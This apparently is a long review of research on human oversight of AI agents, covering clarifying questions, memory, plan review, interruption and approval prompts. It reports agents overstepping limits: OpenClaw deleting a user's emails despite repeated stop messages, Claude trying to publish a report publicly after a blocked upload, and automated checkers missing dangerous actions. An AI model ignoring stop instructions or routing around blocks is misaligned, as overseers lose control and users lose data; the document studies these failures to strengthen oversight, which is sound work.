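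Sun and colleagues started from Seed-OSS-36B, a model with 36 billion parameters, and also trained a version on task success alone. These are the software results, on 488 test tasks with shortened requests:

| Training | Found the right code (F1) | Low-effort sessions | Followed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Task success only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| All three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

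Adding the other two rewards barely reduced task success and made the agent much easier to work with. In preliminary runs with no bonus or penalty for questions, agents asked 4.65 questions per session, and only 51% were good. With the bonuses and penalties, they asked 1.10 per session, and 93% were good. Training on success therefore seems to teach an agent to ask carelessly rather than to guess when a user is available and questions carry no penalty.

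The trained agent also distinguished vague from complete requests better than HiL-Bench could have shown. It asked about 100% of vague software requests, up from 50% before training, and still seldom asked when the request was complete. When it had to repair the code as well as find it, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36% on vague requests but fell slightly on complete ones, from 55.8% to about 53.0%.

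Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work on repairs with three agents. They rated the trained agent 3.75 on average, compared with 3.45 for the untrained one and 3.79 for GPT-5. The trained agent fixed 71% of the problems, compared with 70% for the untrained one and 85% for GPT-5, so people seem to have liked how it worked with them more than what it achieved. They considered its number of questions about right in 79% of sessions. However, it asked them more hard questions than the other agents did, although such questions had stayed rare with the simulated user. Some participants complained that its questions were generic or repeated, or that it went round in circles when they could not supply a detail. *Asking What Matters* (2026) also treats whether a user can answer as a training goal, alongside how much the answer affects the result, but again with a simulated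 user.

### What training with simulated users can establish

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of one small chat model, changing only the simulator, and had 283 people compare the results. When the simulator was an ordinary model instructed to play a user, the trained assistant earned higher rewards with that simulator, but people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 51% of the time. When they first tuned the simulator on real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time.

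A larger role-playing model did not help. It was still too predictable, whereas real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. On a separate benchmark, the choice of user simulator made the most difference in creative writing and no significant difference in maths or coding. An agent that repairs software may therefore suffer less from an unrealistic simulated user than one that helps write a speech. But the experiment tested chat assistants without tools and did not isolate the effect of their questions.

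CollabLLM's simulator was also a role-playing model, and its gains did carry over to people, so such training can be useful. A simulated experiment can show that a reward changes an agent's behaviour, but not that people will know the answers to the agent's questions or accept how many it asks. Testing an agent with a second simulator is an easy check, but it is only informative if the second simulator behaves differently from the first. Sun and colleagues' agent did about as well with four other simulators, but all four were role-playing models. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse with the simulator tuned on real messages.

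### Storing answers for next time

One participant complained that CollabLLM asked for information it already had. Better training might reduce such repetition, but an agent can also keep a record of the user's answers. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) compares keeping a record with letting the agent see more of the conversation. On customer-service tasks for a phone company, GPT-6 Astra repeated questions about the customer's phone line at a rate of 36%. The rate fell to 18% when the agent could see more, and to 1% when it kept a record of what the user had told it. Across all tasks, the full method, which also made the agent review its questions, reduced questions per session from 1.39 to 1.24.

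Answers can also be useful in later tasks. *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 problems in a row with the same simulated user, who had three preferences about how the agent should work. After each session, the agent wrote notes on what it had learned, which it read before the next. The notes generally raised success and reduced how often users had to repeat themselves, but the benefit depended on their quality. They lowered the success of one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, by 1.03%, but raised it by 3.43% after the model was trained to write more complete notes. The notes also improved collaboration in a study with 19 real people over three sessions each, although participants noticed that preferences from one kind of work did not always suit another.

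An agent therefore has to decide what each answer applies to. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) distinguishes four ways to treat a remembered statement, and the quarterly report could need all of them:

- **Keep it:** "our fiscal year begins in February" is useful for every later report.
- **Use it once:** "make this one shorter, the board is busy" should not shorten next year's reports.
- **Check it elsewhere:** the client list may have changed, and the company's database is a better source than the manager's memory.
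- **Ask again:** "do it the other way" may not make clear what should change, or for how long.

*MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system for agents, similarly discards corrections that matter only to the current task and stores others with the conditions under which they apply. Mistakes about scope are worse when the statement is a permission, because an agent could take "yes, email it" about one report as approval to email all of them.

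### Remembering a correction without following it

Agents can repeat a mistake even when they are shown the rule against it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) took 142 corrections from one programmer's conversations with coding agents over two months. They then built 19 new tasks with 29 checks of whether agents followed this person's preferences, such as deleting temporary files at the end. Six models followed 31.6% of the preferences with no memory, 42.5% with Mem0, a common memory program, and 55.0% when shown the full list of rules. Showing them only the relevant rules worked about as well (54.0%). The agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plans and then failed to follow it.

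Compliance rose to 70.1% when each rule also came with a test that a program could run on the agent's work. TellOnce automates this process. It picks out corrections that should last, records where they apply and any exceptions, and revises old rules when the user changes them. Where it can, it also writes a check that can block an action or send work back for revision. If the scope of a correction is unclear, the rule stays inactive. What the user says in the current task overrides stored rules.

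Zhou and colleagues tested TellOnce with three simulated users, who corrected agents during a set of learning tasks and then gave no corrections on new ones. On ClawArena, a set of tasks in which the information changes over time, GPT-5.6 Sol violated a user preference in 39% of its responses with TellOnce, compared with 82% with the best competing memory system and 100% with no memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 still violated a preference in 69% of its responses with TellOnce. On travel planning, the rate was 13–15% for all three models. Task success hardly changed.

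In a further test on software tasks, the corrections were about the quality of the work rather than personal taste. TellOnce raised Sol's score on its first attempt at new tasks from 37.0 to 38.6, and its final score after more conversation from 62.8 to 68.2. Zhou and colleagues did not give each method the same amount of computing, so some of TellOnce's advantage may come from the extra checking.

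### When a stored answer goes out of date

A remembered answer can stop an agent from asking when it should. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk et al., 2026) tested this with simulated users whose preferences changed halfway through the experiment. One agent could ask before acting, another received corrections after mistakes, and a third had both kinds of feedback. All three stored what they learned. The table shows their success on new tasks without further help from the user, before and after the change.

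| Agent | Household, before | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks first | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Receives corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that asked questions only before acting ended up doing worse than one with no memory. Its notes seemed to answer every question, so it stopped asking and kept acting on old preferences. This didn't happen in the shopping tasks, where the same agent did better after preferences changed than before, but still did worse than the agents that received corrections.

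A note can also be too broad from the start. In Liang and colleagues' example, an agent learns that Kate's favourite drink is Coke and brings her one when she is sleepy, but she prefers tea when she is sleepy. The agent doesn't ask first because its note appears to cover the case. After she corrects it, the agent needs to store when she prefers tea, not just that she likes it.

Liang and colleagues also analyse the two kinds of input mathematically. Suppose a user's preferences change $K$ times over $T$ tasks, and a fraction $\gamma$ of the tasks are ambiguous. If the agent updates its notes after the first mistake following each change, and asks $k$ questions with $m$ equally informative answers on each ambiguous task, its expected number of mistakes grows no faster than

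$$K + \gamma T m^{-k}.$$

With 1,000 tasks, 20% of them ambiguous, and two questions with four possible answers each, the second term is $200/16 = 12.5$ mistakes. Five changes of preference would add five more through the first term, ignoring constant factors. Asking reduces the second term but cannot remove the first, because the agent does not realise that preferences have changed. The result assumes that every correction reveals the right action.

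A correction comes too late for a report that the agent has already emailed, so the agent could also reconfirm old answers occasionally. Suppose the company has a 1% chance of changing its fiscal year between reports. With the earlier values of 10 for a correct report and 1 for a question, the agent should check once the chance that its note is out of date exceeds 10%, which happens after 11 reports. If a wrong report is worth −40, the threshold drops to 2%, and the agent should check by the third report.

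## Reviewing plans, correcting work and interrupting

An agent that trusts an out-of-date note will not ask about it, so the manager needs ways to step in without waiting for a question. The manager can edit the plan before work starts, correct a partial result, interrupt the agent, or take over a step and hand the work back. Magentic-UI, Microsoft's open-source research program, supports all of these (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). A lead agent called the Orchestrator directs other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. It treats the user as a team member, so it can assign the user a step.

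### Editing the plan

If a request is unclear, the Orchestrator first asks the user about it. It then shows the user a plan, a list of steps in ordinary language. Each step has a title, details and the name of the agent that will do it. The user can edit the plan, send a message about it or ask for a new one, and no work starts until the user accepts the plan.

At this point, the agent needs to save only the accepted plan and the number of the current step. In each round, the Orchestrator checks whether that step is finished and whether the plan still makes sense, then gives one of the agents its next instruction. If the plan no longer works, perhaps because the sales database is offline, the Orchestrator writes a new one and asks the user to approve it.

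A plan can reveal an assumption that the agent did not recognise it was making. An agent that is certain the manager means calendar quarters will not ask which quarters to use, but it may well write "add up sales for July to September" in its plan. The manager can then correct the mistake before the agent has built anything.

The person overseeing an agent still has to notice its mistakes. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people did six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying credit card bills, in a simulation with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model. Taking part in planning and execution helped people repair flawed plans and wrong steps, but it also made some plans worse, took more mental effort and left people less confident in their decisions. It didn't help them judge which results to trust, possibly because the agent's wrong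 plans looked plausible.

People may also rely on a plan for too long. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced programmers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Several treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent later did. This saved them time when they reviewed its code, but would hide any departure from the plan.

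*Waypoint* (2026) recommends that plans state their assumptions, because a list of steps does not show which steps rest on guesses. This seems sensible, since a wrong date range is much easier to catch when written as "July to September (assuming calendar quarters)" than as "July to September" alone. However, when *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident but were not meaningfully more accurate. The test involved checking an agent's answers to questions rather than approving plans, so stated assumptions might help more before work begins.

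### Correcting a partial result

While the agents work, Magentic-UI lists their actions and screenshots under each step of the plan, then collapses them when the step is done. Suppose the manager opens the August table and sees that it leaves out online sales. To use this correction well, the agent needs the sales data, the calculation behind the table and a record of which later tables depend on it. It can then redo the affected tables and continue from there. An agent that has saved only the finished table has to start again or patch it. Some agents in Gulati and colleagues' tests introduced rounding errors into a budget report by patching.

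Magentic-UI can change the remaining steps of a plan during a task. But four of the 12 people in its user study wanted to change a finished step and rerun the task from there, which suggests that the system handled such corrections less well.

Partial results also give people ideas they did not have when they approved the plan. *Cocoa* (2024) studied a tool in which people and agents share the steps of a research plan. Many participants ran one step at a time so they could use each result to revise the next steps and stop errors from spreading. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* compared an ordinary spreadsheet agent with one that let users intervene at each step. Its 16 participants caught errors that, according to the researchers, a review at the end would have missed.

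Each correction also gives the person more to read. The programmers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed felt that they had to review all the code again after every fix, because the agent might have changed something else. An agent could reduce this work by listing exactly which figures it changed.

### Interrupting the agent

Magentic-UI lets users watch the browser live and pause the agents at any time. The program stores the conversation in a database and regularly saves a snapshot of the agents' internal state, so they can continue when the user sends a message. The snapshot cannot undo actions that affected the outside world, such as an email sent before the pause.

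The cruder method is to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start over. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) argues that this is inefficient and loses useful partial work. But one programmer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study started over because an agent that had gone wrong did not recover when given the right context.

How well agents adapt to changed requirements depends heavily on the model. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, ran six models on 165 web tasks and, 60% of the way through, inserted a message that added, revised or withdrew a requirement. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six, completed 55% of the tasks with an added requirement, compared with 13% when it never received the message. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 38%, and the three open-weight models 30% or less. When agents recovered, they mostly did so within about ten actions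 of the message.

These figures probably understate how well the models handle interruptions. The comparison is with runs that never received the message, not with runs that had the full request from the start, so some failures must come from tasks the models could not do anyway. The models are also about a year old, and a language model wrote the users' messages.

When an agent resumes after an interruption, it has to update any earlier work that the new instruction affects. In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's search form and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the form and recalculated the route before answering. Similarly, if the manager interrupts to say "fiscal", the agent has to change the dates that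 select the sales data as well as the title of the report.

### Taking over and handing back

The user can also click into Magentic-UI's browser and do a step themselves, such as logging in to the mailing service. The agent gives up control immediately, and the interface reminds the user to tell the agent about any changes.

The reminder matters because the agent did not make those changes itself. If the manager removes a former client from the mailing list and hands back control without mentioning it, an agent working from its earlier copy of the list could send that client the report. The agent should save where it stopped but reread the page before acting, because even a careful manager may forget to mention a change.

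Participants in the Magentic-UI study took over mostly because the agent was slow or had made a mistake. Some also wanted to make certain choices themselves, or to keep passwords and other sensitive information away from the agent. A better model would reduce takeovers prompted by slowness or mistakes, but not necessarily those prompted by personal choice or privacy.

### Tests of Magentic-UI

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require web searches, files and code. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. One simulated user ran on o4-mini, a stronger model, and the other ran on GPT-4o but had extra information about each question, including a human-written plan for solving it.

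| Help available | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which the agent asked for help | Requests per question, when it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – | – |
| User with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| User with side information | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

These rates leave out much of the help the agents received. The simulated user also commented on the plans, and it gave the final answer whenever the agents produced none. The user with side information gave the final answer on 18% of the questions, and the human-written plans often contained the answer. If all of those answers were right, they would account for 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained. Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in whenever they like. But for a user who doesn't already know how to solve the task, the results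 are more likely to overstate that value.

In the user study, 12 people were given three tasks to run at the same time: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. Three-quarters found the system easy to use, but only 41.7% wanted to use it frequently. Many edited plans to add their own preferences, and ten tried to change the plan during the work, with mixed success. Several wanted to leave the agents in the background, and one said that watching throughout "defeats the whole purpose". Another noticed that the agent was taking ticket prices from an unofficial website but trusted it anyway. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these features improved the results.

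### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study covers far more people, though nearly all of them were using Claude Code for software. People with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of the agent's actions in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

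Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since someone who refuses an action at a prompt doesn't need to interrupt it later. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people discovering the option, since Claude Code requires manual approval until the user changes the setting. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who stopped using it sooner.

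Besides offering choices and clarifying requests, Claude often stopped to collect test results or diagnostic information (21%). People mostly interrupted to add context or corrections, or because Claude was slow or doing too much. An interruption is not always a sign of failure, since in 7% of interruptions people had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks.

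In late 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. This does not show that intervening less makes an agent succeed more. Anthropic released better models during those months, and a better model both succeeds more often and needs less help. The staff also had time to learn how to write requests. The success figure covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is an average over sessions in general. Claude also judged which sessions succeeded.

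Even a comparison of individual sessions could mislead. Suppose an agent completes 95% of easy tasks without help. It completes 30% of hard tasks alone and 50% with five interventions. If people always help with the hard tasks, sessions with more interventions succeed less often, even though the interventions are useful. To measure the effect, researchers would have to randomize when people may intervene.

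### When an interruption fails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent began deleting emails. A screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent continued, and she had to run to the computer it was working on.

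Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the Meta executive's entire inbox, but the Daily Star reports in *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* that it moved hundreds of emails to the trash or archived them. If the Daily Star is right, she could probably recover most of them.

#### Losing the instruction

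Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. She says the summary left out her instruction to wait. When she later asked whether the agent remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated it. This reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question repeated the instruction.

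Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with another agent and a similar instruction. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing without permission in 100 sessions. After compaction, when it was told to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these, compared with 2 of the 25 in which the summary kept it. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so a reminder helps but does not reliably prevent them.

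Compaction seems especially likely to remove this kind of instruction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries of real programming sessions dropped instructions about how to work or what not to touch six times as often as descriptions of what to build. In its separate benchmark tests, compaction barely changed task scores. A test that measures only task success can therefore miss that an agent has become less safe.

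A simple remedy is to store such instructions, including the manager's "don't email the clients before I've seen it", separately and add them back after each summary. Wang and colleagues' version preserved over 90% of the instructions in three test settings, whereas the summaries they tested kept 17% on average.

#### Ignoring the stop message

Compaction does not explain why the agent ignored Yue's stop messages, because those messages were new. The software may have held them back until the agent finished a series of commands, or the model may have received them and continued; her posts do not show which happened. A stop message works only if the software delivers it promptly and the model obeys it. A stop button that ends the program does not depend on the model. Yue eventually ended the program herself by shutting down every process on the computer, which she could not do from her phone.

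#### Stopping too late

A stop can also come too late, even if it works perfectly. If sending the report takes the agent two seconds and the manager needs ten to see what is happening and press pause, watching the screen will not protect the clients. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer actions that people can undo, such as saving a draft, doing a trial run or moving a file to a recycle bin. The agent could schedule the email for an hour later, giving the manager time to cancel it.

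### Reviewing every step or stepping in when needed

If the quarterly report takes 40 actions and the manager spends 30 seconds reviewing each one, the review takes 20 minutes, which may be longer than some managers would need to write the report themselves from last year's template. Stepping in only when needed takes far less time, but the manager has to notice problems.

Close supervision catches mistakes. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised a web agent live were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's plan and its actions, felt less in control and became less aware of the manipulative designs. Few people may supervise this closely for long. In the survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of software practitioners reviewed changes step by step, while 40.2% let the agent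 run with little monitoring. Lack of time, fatigue or too much information sometimes led 42.1% to cut short or skip their review of the agent's reasoning.

People who step in when needed can miss errors, because many give no sign that anything is wrong. A manager will notice an agent stuck on a login page, but not one that adds up the wrong months, because the resulting report looks just like a correct one. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people were better at spotting a hidden defect immediately after a visible failure, but that this advantage shrank once the agent had done something correctly in between.

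Anthropic argues against requiring approval for every action because it thinks people mainly need to be able to intervene when it matters. It has a commercial interest in agents that people find convenient, but the evidence on fatigue supports its view. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test it before they release it. That check isn't available for an email that has already gone to clients.

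For the quarterly report, a few well-placed checks seem better than constant review or waiting for signs of trouble. The manager could review the plan, the first finished table, and the draft before the agent sends it. If each check has a 60% chance of catching the wrong quarter, and the checks are independent, the manager will miss the error all three times in about 6% of cases. The real figure would probably be higher, because someone who overlooks "July to September" in the plan may overlook it again in the draft. The agent should also have to wait for the last check, since a manager in a meeting cannot interrupt it in time.

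## Approval before risky actions

An approval prompt makes the agent wait for permission before it acts. The agent cannot email the quarterly report until the manager allows it, so the manager no longer has to spot a mistake while the agent is still working. How well this protects the clients depends on which actions trigger a prompt, what the prompt shows, and whether the manager still reads it after answering fifty others.

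### What happens at a prompt

Commercial agents handle approval in broadly the same way. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the agent pauses before a consequential action, gives a person structured information, and resumes only after an explicit decision that the software records. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes much the same sequence. With the quarterly report, it could go like this:

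1. The agent calls the email tool. Before the call runs, the surrounding software classifies it as a message to people outside the company, which needs approval.
2. The software holds the call and saves the agent's place in the task.
3. The manager sees what the call would do: the list of recipients, the text of the email, and the attached report with the months it covers. A prompt that only asks whether to allow "send_email" shows none of this.
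4. The manager allows or refuses the email, and the software records the decision along with the exact message. If the agent later changes the attachment, it needs a new approval.
5. If the manager allows the email, the software sends it and the agent continues. If not, the agent receives the refusal, ideally with a reason, and can fix the report or leave the email as a draft.

The manager may be able to edit an action as well as approve or refuse it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also return control to the person, who changes the details before the action runs. A manager who spots a former client on the mailing list could then remove that address instead of refusing the whole email.

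An agent has to ask for approval before it acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if the agent asks after doing something irreversible, the person is only being notified and has no control.

### Which actions need approval

Software can sort actions by the tool they use, by whether anyone can undo them, or by how much damage they could do. For the quarterly report, these methods give different answers:

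| Action | By tool | By reversibility | By potential damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read last year's report | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Open the payroll file | Allow | Allow | Ask |
| Delete a temporary chart | Ask | Ask | Allow |
| Save the email as a draft | Ask | Allow | Allow |
| Email the clients | Ask | Ask | Ask |

Sorting actions by tool is easiest because every call names its tool, but it treats saving a draft the same as sending a message to every client. Sorting by reversibility separates those two actions, but it still interrupts the manager before the agent deletes a chart it could redraw in seconds. It also lets the agent open the payroll file without approval, since reading a file leaves nothing to undo. Sorting by potential damage works best here, but the software then needs information that may not be in the call, such as who the recipients are or whether a file has a backup.

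*Securing Computer-Use Agents* suggests logging low-risk steps to check afterwards and showing a preview or an approval prompt before high-impact ones. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the agent runs freely until it meets a warning sign, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence.

The value of a prompt also depends on the person who answers it. Suppose an action has a probability $p$ of being wrong, and refusing a wrong action avoids damage $D$. If the person notices a fraction $r$ of wrong actions and the interruption has a cost of $c$, the prompt is worthwhile when

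$$p\,D\,r > c.$$

If 5% of reports are wrong, a wrong report has a value of −40 and each prompt subtracts 1, the manager has to notice at least half of the wrong reports for the prompts to break even. This assumes that the manager never refuses a correct report.

### Commands that hide their effects

Even an attentive person can approve something harmful if the prompt shows only a command. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean && make", which programmers use to delete temporary files and rebuild a program. A settings file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it can remove only temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another.

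The Caper system runs a command before deciding whether to approve it. It first saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, which has no network connection, then runs the command, holds back the output and summarises what changed. A language model compares the changes with the user's request. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the new state. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the command was blocked.

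In one test, the user asked the agent to update a database with "make migrate", a command that also deletes three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part of the command that did the update.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command.

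| What the approving model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approving model | 71.6% | – |
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the model could not see the effects of actions, it could prevent harm only by treating every action as suspicious. When a system showed the agent its changes afterwards and relied on the agent to undo them, harm remained in 35.3% of the dangerous tasks.

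On a second set of 682 programming tasks, Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 19.7% to 6.7%. The share of tasks that the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%, because it declined or stopped more often.

These tests used a language model as the approver, so they don't show how much a person would gain from seeing the effects. Caper also cannot undo anything that leaves its workspace, so it cannot do a trial run of the email to clients. The prompt can display the recipients and the attachment, but the manager still has to notice that the months are wrong.

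### Automated permission checks

Claude Code, like Caper, can use a language model as the approver. In its manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the software sorts them:

- Tools that only read or search run without review, as do actions covered by a user's narrow standing rules.
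- Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because programmers can inspect and reverse them later.
- Everything else goes to the checking model, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The checking model first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If that decision is to block, the model reasons about the action more carefully before making the final decision. In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second step reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the second step raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

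The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. A manager's instruction to "get the report out this week" could also be mistaken for consent to actions the manager hasn't approved.

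When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software asks the user for input. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar feature. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, an area closed off from the rest of the computer, and a separate agent reviews its requests to act outside it. The reviewer considers the user's intent and the action's likely impact. OpenAI says sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

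### Anthropic's August 2026 study

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents usage figures, an experiment and a comparison of real sessions as evidence for the change.

Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them. Anthropic sees this as a sign that many people click through prompts without reading them. That may well be true, but the percentages are weak evidence for it. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which does not get tired, approves about 99% of requests. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another approach.

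The experiment is much stronger evidence of inattention. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with Claude Code in a workspace built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%).

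Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people refused only six that the check allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding this human review to the check would therefore raise detection from 937 to 943 commands (89.0% to 89.6%). If people were equally good at spotting every command, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the check missed. They caught six, so the commands that the check missed were probably harder for people to spot as well. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that people cannot safely approve actions every few steps, but notes that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

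With a detection rate of 13.6%, few prompts would be worth the interruption. In the earlier example, where 5% of reports are wrong and each prompt causes a loss of 1, a wrong report would have to cause a loss of about 147 before the prompt was worthwhile.

#### Attention during a session

People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

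#### What the experiment leaves open

The workspace was artificial and a dangerous command could not hurt the testers' own files, so they may have cared less than they would about their own projects. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could instead have made them more careful. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners linked how closely they checked requests to risk, trust and time pressure, all of which differ between a paid test and a normal working day.

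Anthropic was also testing its own product, on the kind of commands it was built to block. It did not report a false alarm rate for this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The earlier false alarm rate of 0.4% makes this less worrying, though it comes from an older version and from Anthropic's own staff. None of these problems seems large enough to account for the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, but I don't expect either percentage to hold exactly elsewhere.

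#### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how explicitly the user had requested the action and how severe any harm was, from 0 (overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible damage to a whole company). Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode contained harm that was rated 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested. Deleting rows from a live database counts as 7. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

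This comparison cannot show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The sessions were also not a random sample, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate.

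The same problem affects the productivity figures. Business users who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes, but the teams that adopted it may already have differed from the others.

#### Where Anthropic still recommends human review

Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business depends on). Some of its customers go further. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action by hand when working on live systems. A manager at Garner Health set up auto mode so that it never approves emails or chat messages to other people.

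The quarterly report calls for the same exception. The August figures cover only programming, so the exception has mattered more since October 2026, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

### Standing permission rules

The manager could make that exception with a standing rule, which usually allows a certain kind of action, forbids it, or requires the agent to ask each time. A rule in the software's settings remains when the software summarises a long session, unlike Summer Yue's instruction to wait, which she gave in the conversation. According to Anthropic, before Claude Code runs its automated check, it applies any rules that forbid an action or require a prompt. The manager could therefore use auto mode for the tables and still get a prompt before the email.

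People often write rules that are too broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed, for example, any Python program to run, which is practically the same as allowing everything. Auto mode ignores rules this broad.

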